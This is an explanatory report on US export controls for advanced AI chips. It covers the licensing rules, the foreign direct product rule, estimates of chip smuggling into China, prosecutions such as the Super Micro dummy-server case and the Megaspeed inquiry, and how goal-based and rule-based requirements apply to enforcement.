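# Enforcing AI chip export controls: how the rules are written, checked and evaded

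## What the controls cover and how chips reach their buyers

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, chiefly to keep the chips out of China. The restrictions began in October 2022 and now also cover the servers that contain the chips, the fast memory used with them and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR govern "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, the same AI chip can rank products for an online shop or help model a nuclear explosion.

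BIS has given several reasons for the controls. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, a December 2024 review by the audit office of Congress, the agency reported that China could use advanced chips to modernize its military, develop nuclear weapons and conduct espionage. A month before the first rule, the National Security Advisor had also announced a broader aim. The United States had long tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, and it would now try to keep as large a lead as possible. The most recent rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), adds cyber-espionage and disinformation to the list of dangers. (It writes "super intelligence" where earlier rules wrote "artificial intelligence", following an executive order.)

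These reasons point to different standards of success. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) argue that the government has not settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions under which it grows. The choice makes a large difference to enforcement, because a few hundred smuggled chips in a weapons laboratory would defeat a control aimed at the military but would barely affect a contest over total computing power.

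### When an export needs a license

An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, and who will use it for what.

BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which each numbered entry describes a class of goods by its technical properties. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so a controlled chip is still controlled when it is mounted in a server. In December 2024, BIS added paragraph 3A090.c to cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Other entries have a ".z" paragraph for goods such as encryption hardware that also reach the performance limits for advanced chips. Goods not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be exported without a license.

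BIS sorts destination countries into groups. The important one here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), D:5 includes China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is named separately in the chip rules. Cambodia left D:5 in February 2026.

The buyer's identity can trigger a license requirement even when the destination alone would not. Since November 17, 2023, a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau has needed a license wherever it operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated this in May 2026 after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied. BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names companies and institutions that need a license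 for most or all goods under the EAR. A 2025 rule would extend the list to any firm at least half owned by listed entities, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps that rule on hold until January 10, 2027.

An export license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State review applications alongside Commerce, and BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the matter to the president. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant must bring enough evidence to overturn an expected refusal, whereas "case-by-case review" begins with no such expectation.

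A license exception lets exporters ship without a license if the sale meets every condition. GAO describes two that matter for chips. Under Notified Advanced Computing, an exporter notifies BIS of a planned sale of certain chips to an arms-embargoed country and learns within 25 days whether it needs a license. BIS had received 66 applications for this exception by late 2024. The other, Advanced Computing Authorized, requires no notice, but it excludes products designed or marketed for data centers and any sale to China or to a buyer headquartered there.

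In December 2026, a seller needs a license to ship a server full of Nvidia's best chips to a university in Beijing or to the Frankfurt office of a company based in Beijing. Shipments to a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia have also needed a license since November 19, 2026, when BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to the rule because of the risk of diversion. An American cloud company's data center in Malaysia can receive the server without a license if the seller reports the transaction. A German company's data center in Frankfurt can also receive it without a license, unless the seller knows that the data center will supply a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

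### How US law follows a chip abroad

Most of these chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States, but US law can still apply to them. BIS's *Part 734*, the chapter of the EAR on scope, extends US controls to all goods of US origin "wherever located". It also covers foreign-made goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of the product's value, usually 25 percent, but 10 percent for a few destinations and zero for some sensitive goods.

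The decisive provision for chips is the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how an item was made and can apply even if the item contains no American parts. A foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component, such as a key machine, is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Different versions of the rule add conditions about the item, its destination or its buyer. The version for advanced chips applies to all destinations, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026.

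This mechanism can cover ordinary goods. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which two German subsidiaries of Bosch made sensors and automotive software with equipment that counted as a direct product of US technology. The products needed American licenses because the equipment was a major component of the subsidiaries' plants and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. Bosch paid a penalty of about $36 million.

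Whether an item under the EAR needs a license depends on its classification, destination and user, and these questions still apply after the first sale. The same rules govern a "reexport", which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and a "transfer (in-country)", which can happen without the item moving. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.16*, defines such a transfer as "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country. BIS's online guidance on reexports says that a US-origin item stays under the EAR however many times its owners resell it.

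The United States can claim jurisdiction this broad more easily than it can enforce it. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that no allied country has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. An act in Singapore or Malaysia that breaks American law may break no local law, and American investigators have no automatic right to inspect a foreign company's books.

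### The path of one server

Nvidia designs a processor in California and sends the design to a chip plant, usually one owned by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The plant makes the processors on silicon wafers, and a packaging firm joins each one to its high-bandwidth memory. At this stage Nvidia knows where its product is, because it placed the order. The plant has the harder task of judging whether a customer who sends it a design is acting for someone else.

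The finished chips go to a server builder such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some data center operators buy from Nvidia directly, some from the server builder, and some through middlemen. In the longest chain, the builder sells to a distributor, the distributor to a reseller, and the reseller to the data center. A handful of large companies, such as Arrow Electronics, Ingram Micro and TD Synnex, handle most of the distribution, and they rarely sell to end customers. The resellers are numerous, small and spread across the world.

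With each sale, the earlier sellers have less direct knowledge of who has the server. Once the builder has sold it, Nvidia relies on the builder for information about the buyer. The distributor knows which reseller it sold to, but has only the reseller's word for who the final customer is. After the reseller sells the server, none of the companies above it in the chain has a contract with the buyer. The data center's operator can also rent computing time to customers unknown to any of the sellers.

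BIS has more information than any single seller. License applications and export filings name quantities and end users, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that they record cumulative shipments, so officials cannot use them to determine which chips are in a given building today. BIS also receives no license application for sales that don't need a license.

Legal responsibility also weakens as chips are resold. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what happens after a resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability. A seller must ask questions about a suspicious detail in a transaction and cannot protect itself by avoiding the answers. The foreign reseller is liable too, since the controls still apply to the goods after they are sold abroad. BIS can fine it from Washington, but a criminal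 case needs an indictment and then an extradition. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that document checks can realistically confirm only that American companies and their subsidiaries are not selling directly to forbidden customers. Such checks don't cover the resellers, the part of the trade where they would be most useful.

### Four forms of diversion

Diversion means moving a controlled item to a place, user or use that its export authorization does not allow. The authorization may be a license, an exception, or the fact that the declared sale needed neither. This definition covers four rather different things.

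In *physical smuggling*, a server reaches a country where it is allowed, and someone then ships it on to China without a license. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to trace three pathways by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach Chinese users. It attributed China's success in obtaining the chips to gaps in enforcement and in coordination between jurisdictions.

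Buyers who cannot buy openly sometimes use a false or front customer. The customer named on the papers is a shell, an alias or an agent, so the deception comes before the export. Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 over sales to a customer that BIS identified as an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List. The combined penalties came to $140 million. Smugglers often use front customers too, but no smuggling is needed if the real buyer receives the goods at the address on the invoice.

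*Misuse of chipmaking plants or tools.* A barred company can have a foreign plant make its chips, or obtain the machines to make them itself. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that Huawei had got past TSMC's weak checks on end customers. Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed reexports of chipmaking equipment. Such violations don't always involve forged documents. The companies' compliance staff had misread the rules, treating machines assembled in South Korea as foreign-made under a test that does not appear in the EAR.

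In the simplest kind of in-country transfer, only a server's user or purpose changes after delivery, to one that requires a license. The server stays in the declared data center under its declared owner. The change involves no customs check, and an inspector who counted the machines would find them all present.

### Renting was a gap before it was a violation

For many years, a Chinese company that could not buy controlled chips could rent time on them. The chips stay in, say, a Malaysian data center, and only data and results cross the border. The EAR dealt with the movement of goods, software and technology, none of which moved in a rental. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*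 (2026).

This is why remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them, was mostly lawful. But the hardware still had to reach the data center legally, and from late 2023 a Chinese-headquartered firm needed a license to acquire the servers itself, even abroad. In January 2026 BIS made a ban on unauthorized remote use a condition of certain chip sales to China. By then, Tang and Tran were calling the cloud a "path of least resistance", and the House of Representatives had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law.

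The November 2026 rule closed much of the gap in controls on remote access by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that supply Chinese companies with computing power above a set threshold. BIS (2026) presented it as bringing remote access into line with the existing controls on shipments. The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of data centers that had served such customers earlier, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". Still, estimates of how much computing power Chinese companies have used abroad are different from estimates of diversion, though the two are easy to confuse.

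### Timeline

- **October 2022:** BIS issues the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS covers many more chips, after Nvidia had sold China slightly slower versions, and extends the license requirement to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme in three tiers, and a day later BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets new duties for chip plants and packagers.
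- **May 2025:** BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule; the duties for plants and packagers remain.
- **January 2026:** BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves certain chips for China, among them Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts remote access, adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

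## How much has been diverted, and how

No one has counted the controlled chips in China. Smugglers misdescribe their goods to customs, and Chinese buyers have no reason to report purchases to Washington, so researchers rely on court cases, journalism, online listings and trade statistics. Their estimates run from 10,000 chips in 2024 alone to the equivalent of 1.6 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025.

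### The main estimates

The most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, measured in 8-bit operations per second. A newer B200 chip counts as about two and a half. The median would be about a third of all AI computing power in China, or roughly what the American company xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than legal imports and domestic production combined. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

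Epoch estimated how much was diverted in two ways. On the supply side, it listed public allegations of chip diversion from 2024 and 2025, including those in indictments and newspapers. These covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered schemes, assuming that investigators and reporters had found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted computing power, with a median of 25 percent.

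A rough calculation shows that the estimate depends mostly on the assumed detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators have found. Two cases described below, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up about nine tenths of Epoch's list. If three quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips went to China (the midpoints of Epoch's ranges), and 80 percent of all the reporting is accurate, the list shrinks to about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The true total is then about 190,000 if investigators found 80 percent of the smuggling, and 1.5 million if they found 10 percent. Epoch's full supply-side model gives almost the same range, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling, so Epoch bases its assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

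The other side of the estimate is based on dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and openly advertised. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that more than 70 distributors claimed to have them, and the *New York Times* reported nearly 100 stores that did. Epoch multiplied a plausible number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by a plausible volume for each (about 200 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own imports. This gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is so high because the model multiplies two very uncertain numbers.

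Epoch then averaged random draws from the two models, which it acknowledges narrows the range and raises the median. The narrower range would be justified if the two models were independent, but several of the same smugglers appear on both lists, so the published range is probably too narrow.

An earlier model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, covered only 2024. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips diverted that year, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model simulated two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries. In the other, real cloud companies act as fronts, buying in bulk from server builders or chip designers and sending part of the order on to China.

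CNAS drew the inputs for its estimate from reporting by six news outlets and checked the result against a search of three Chinese online marketplaces, which found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls this evidence patchy and likely unreliable. Dealers can advertise servers they don't have or that another dealer is also advertising. CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power for AI training that China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1 to 40 percent.

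A third estimate, from the newsletter that published ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, carried the CNAS figure forward into 2025. Epoch's comparison of the three, converted to H100-equivalents, looks like this:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
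| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are fairly close, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used CNAS's method for the Chinese market.

Epoch estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds. Computing power grew faster because Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 belonged to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Policy also affected demand. In April 2025 the United States began to require a license for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips by July.

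In September 2026, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records, a source that doesn't depend on prosecutors or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3 billion gap would buy about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of Epoch's median, through Malaysia alone. Smuggling would explain the gap, but so could differences in how the two countries classify goods and record their origin. Customs totals also don't identify the chips inside a server.

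Counting only chips that documents mention by name gives a far smaller number. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the total, and they leave out any chips that smugglers kept out of the documents or didn't name. The university purchases are tiny beside Epoch's estimate, but most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and defense industry, so the purchases matter more if the controls are meant to keep chips from the military.

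### Super Micro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men linked to the server builder Super Micro. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

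According to prosecutors, the defendants got a company in Southeast Asia, "Company-1", to order servers from Super Micro and pose as the end user. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and most headlines use this purchase total. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage quoted by Epoch AI, they also say that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered at the defendants' direction ended up there. For its own model, Epoch assumed that the servers that went to China were worth between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

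Super Micro's compliance team should have caught the scheme before the first large shipment. Prosecutors say Company-1 couldn't have stored or used all the servers it was buying, so comparing its orders with its data center space would have shown the mismatch. But the team was relying on documents that Company-1's executives and the defendants had allegedly falsified together, and one of the defendants was on Super Micro's board.

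The company also audited the customer's storage sites in August 2025, about three months after the $510 million of servers had left for China. The conspirators allegedly prepared for such visits by setting out thousands of non-working replicas. They later staged some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. Counting boxes and stickers cannot detect this kind of fraud, because the labeled replicas match the expected count. Prosecutors describe the second staging only as an attempt to pass the inspection, so the government's inspectors may not have been deceived.

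Both sets of inspectors could have expected something like this. In December 2024, *The Information*, a technology news outlet, reported that smugglers who were told of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of Super Micro servers already in China onto other machines. Gregory Allen quoted the report in written testimony to the House science committee in 2025.

Prosecutors filed an indictment against Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, on March 17, 2026, and the docket shows that he pleaded guilty on October 8, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. This explains why some news reports that October described him as indicted and others as convicted. The case is number 1:26-cr-00100 in the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted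 AI servers to China* (2026). Of the four counts Sun admitted, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) lists conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, gives the fourth as obstruction of justice.

Sun's guilty plea does not resolve the cases against Liaw and Chang. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the board, and that Chang has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which said in August that its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme. Sun is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Patel reports that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, so a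 jury has yet to test most of the evidence.

### Smaller schemes and the checks they met

Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, involved exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. It is the large American case with the strongest proof, because Hao Global, a company in Texas, and its owner pleaded guilty. Epoch lists 1,776 H100s from Hao Global that, according to the plea deal, probably reached China. At about $25,000 each, the price implied by another case on Epoch's list, those chips would be worth around $44 million.

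Customs relied on the export paperwork, where shippers declare what is in the box, and the smugglers in this case gave false descriptions. A false description works unless an officer opens the box or already has reason to suspect the sender. Chinese dealers have told reporters they do the same, and CNAS mentions shipments labeled as tea or toys.

In the Thailand case, prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips and violate export controls. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* says the three "sought" millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. These remain allegations. The relevant check was the seller's inquiry into whether its Thai customer was the real buyer. Prosecutors can charge a conspiracy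 even if no goods arrive, so the charges alone do not establish that this check failed.

The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four US residents in a Florida case over exports of Nvidia processors to China. Epoch lists the case under the name of a front company, Janford Realtor, and counts 400 A100s, an older chip. Questions from the seller should have been enough to expose this scheme too, because a real estate business has no obvious use for 400 AI processors.

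Some visits to customers were instead meant to check that equipment was properly installed. Epoch quotes a report about a broker called "William", who was arranging a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia staff were required to inspect the installation on site.

In the autumn of 2026, US prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China, Constantin reports. In November, a Chinese national faced charges over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

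### Megaspeed and the missing 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest unresolved case. According to a press report that Epoch quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the machines at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000 processors. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, mostly of the Blackwell generation.

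The gap is evidence of diversion but doesn't prove it. Chips that were in storage, in transit or lawfully resold would also be missing from a count of installed machines. Under Epoch's model, anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 could have gone to China. C4ADS says some of the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China, which would be a reason to investigate further.

Unlike the buyers in the Florida and Thailand cases, Megaspeed was a real cloud business and bought its hardware from Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, so the seller's lack of contact with the final buyer cannot explain the gap. The obvious check was to compare deliveries with installed machines as the orders grew. The official timeline suggests that serious scrutiny came late. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details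 of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). It asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean officers also visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, which is meant to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. They also interviewed Alice Huang, then the chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

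By then Megaspeed had been buying chips for about two years, and a no-sell list stops only future deliveries.

No court has found that Megaspeed diverted anything, and the company says its business is "legitimate and lawful". AFP's *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the company announced an internal investigation and an inventory audit in November 2026. Singapore's police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning. Investigations of Megaspeed and six other people continue.

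Singapore's police had no American export rule to enforce, so they looked for false statements to sellers. They took a similar approach in a separate case in 2025, when Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Singapore and the United States also seem to have cooperated poorly. Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for eight months and asked the United States for help, but received little, according to the sources in CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* (2026).

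### How Nvidia's account changed

In May 2025, Nvidia was publicly disputing reports of smuggling while it argued against tighter controls. It said "there is no evidence of chip diversion", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*.

Nvidia's "no evidence" claim was wrong when the company made it in May. Several newspapers had described the Chinese market for smuggled chips the year before, and Singapore had charged its three suspects in February. Prosecutors date the $510 million of Super Micro shipments to between late April and mid-May, and Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records in May. Nvidia may not have known about the Super Micro scheme, which the indictment describes as hidden even from Super Micro's compliance team, but its claim was about whether evidence existed at all.

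On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." But he maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026), and he attributed the smuggling to a supply chain too complicated to track (AP, *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*, 2026).

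Huang (2026) was more careful in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He wrote that, as far as he was aware, Nvidia had not supplied controlled chips to any buyer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips". He thus concedes that diversion happens and denies only that Nvidia believed it of a particular buyer, a distinction that bears on the company's legal liability. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

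The senators had another reason to doubt Nvidia's judgment of Megaspeed, because Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing rejects the allegation. He testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a spy. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors to justify chip sales to China (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The public record doesn't establish this, but it does show that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed within weeks of saying that there was no evidence of diversion.

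### The schemes nobody found

These cases, including those involving dummy servers, are known only because someone discovered them. Prosecutions reveal schemes that left messages, payments or camera footage within investigators' reach, and they often involve a defendant in the United States. A scheme run entirely abroad, by people who never travel to the United States, is more likely to be exposed by a newspaper or never come to light. The known cases may therefore misrepresent both how chips are smuggled and how many.

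Epoch points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, since catching a smuggler once can expose years of earlier shipments. This is one reason it assumed a higher detection rate than for some other illicit trades. It also means a few large discoveries can dominate the total, as the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases do. One undiscovered scheme of Super Micro's size would add up to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

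The same records can't show how well the checks work, because that would require knowing how many attempts each check stopped. A refused order rarely leads to an indictment, and Epoch deliberately left attempts known to have failed off its list. The public record would look much the same even if compliance teams turned away nine front companies for every one they served.

Delays in bringing cases to light also distort the count of known cases. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around 2024, and the indictment became public in March 2026. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed investigation in 2024 and published the details in November 2026. Schemes that started in 2026 may not reach a court until 2028, so a fall in known cases for the latest year would not be good evidence that smuggling had declined. A rise in prosecutions is just as hard to interpret, because it could reflect more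 smuggling or more investigators.

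## Goal-based and rule-based requirements

Super Micro ran checks on its customer in Southeast Asia, but prosecutors say many of the servers went on to China. A company in that position has complied with a law that requires only those checks, but has broken one that requires it to keep the servers out of China.

A *rule-based requirement* is a duty to take exact steps or stay within an exact limit. A *goal-based requirement* is a duty to achieve a stated result by whatever method the company chooses. *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation* (Decker 2018), a study for the British government, illustrates the difference with road safety. Officials who want fewer accidents on motorways can set a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, or they can require drivers to go no faster than is prudent. If they set a limit, they decide in advance what counts as safe, and the police need only a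 radar gun to check it. Under a duty of prudence, each driver decides while driving what speed is safe, and a police officer has to judge whether that decision was reasonable given the fog or traffic that day.

Both approaches have predictable flaws. A speed limit can allow driving at 70 in thick fog, which endangers everyone, and forbid driving at 75 on an empty road, which is harmless. The duty of prudence handles both cases better, but drivers can't be sure beforehand what an officer will consider prudent. Under exact rules, companies may hunt for loopholes or stop thinking about what the rules are for. Decker cites the presidential inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which concluded that regulation had created "rule-following automatons". Under broad goals, cautious companies may give up harmless business, while bolder ones may treat a possible penalty as a business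 cost. There is little systematic evidence on which approach works better, and most of the arguments are theoretical.

Most laws combine goal-based and rule-based requirements. British employers have a broad duty to protect their workers, and the safety regulator also publishes approved codes of practice. An employer can depart from a code but must then justify its own method. BIS could offer exporters a similar choice. However, a company might look for loopholes in the detailed rules and appeal to the broad goal only when challenged, a risk Decker notes for financial firms.

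### The cost of precision

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of legal commands, focuses on when officials decide what the law requires. A "standard" here is a command such as "drive prudently", whose exact content a court or agency settles only after someone has acted. Rules usually take more work to write, because officials must work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work afterwards, because people have to predict what the law requires of them and an official has to judge each case. People are also more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out how it applies to them.

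Whether a precise rule or a general standard is cheaper depends on the number of cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that the rule costs $5 million more to write and that each decision under the standard takes an extra $20,000 of lawyers' and officials' time. The rule becomes cheaper after 250 decisions, but only if those decisions come before it goes out of date. BIS had to rewrite its first chip limits after a year. Other agencies would have struggled to respond so fast. According to a 1995 account that Decker quotes, the US Environmental Protection Agency needed more than three years to issue a rule.

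By this reasoning, export controls should use precise rules for chips and standards for customers. Every H200 has the same performance, so BIS can decide once how to treat it and apply that decision to every sale. False customers vary more. The alleged ones so far range from a real estate business to a company that ordered $2.5 billion of servers, and no list of forbidden features would have covered both. American law roughly follows this division. It sets numerical limits for chips, including one on total processing performance (TPP), and judges many sellers by what they knew about their customers.

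Decker points out that this kind of analysis assumes officials would give the law the same content whether they decided it before or after the event. That assumption is doubtful for smuggling, because smugglers can learn from an exact rule what to avoid. A vaguer law doesn't remove the problem. Some studies have found that people stretch the evidence when they work under precise rules and stretch the meaning of the goal when they work under goals.

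### One aim, written four ways

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, divides legal duties by two questions. Does the law specify actions or results? And does it deal with one contributor to a problem or with the problem as a whole? The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, which adapts this scheme to the regulation of dangerous industries, gives examples of all four combinations:

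- **Prescribed means:** a company must install a particular type of valve.
- **Measured result:** a company must keep its sulfur dioxide emissions below a certain level.
- **Management system:** a company must analyze its own risks and run a safety program.
- **General duty:** a company must avoid accidents, and it is liable if they happen.

Suppose an American company sells 10,000 chips to a data center in Malaysia, and the government wants to prevent those chips from reaching China. BIS could write that aim into the export license in any of the four ways.

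| Type of duty | How the license might read | Who chooses the method | What shows compliance | Who bears the blame if the chips reach China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed means | "Obtain a signed statement from the end user, check the buyer against the Entity List and record every serial number." | BIS | Completed forms | BIS, if the seller took every step |
| Measured result | "All 10,000 chips must be in the named data center whenever an inspector counts them." | The seller and the data center | The count | Whoever owes the count, however the chips left |
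| Management system | "Analyze how someone could divert the chips, adopt a plan to prevent it and review the plan every year." | The seller, within criteria from BIS | The plan, and records that staff follow it | The seller, if the plan was poor or staff ignored it |
| General duty | "Do not let the chips reach China." | The seller | Nothing, until chips turn up in China | The seller |

An evader would respond to each version differently. The obvious response to prescribed means is to supply perfect paperwork. False documents like those alleged in the Super Micro case can make a seller's files complete while the servers are on their way to China. The National Academies describe prescribed means as easy to monitor but further removed from the harm the regulator cares about. The forms still have some value because prosecutors can bring charges over a false one, as in Singapore.

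An evader can pass a count only by producing 10,000 chips or convincing copies of them, which is harder than forging a signature. The conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly used dummy servers to do this. It is easier to keep every chip in place and rent them all to a company in Beijing, which would not violate the letter of the license.

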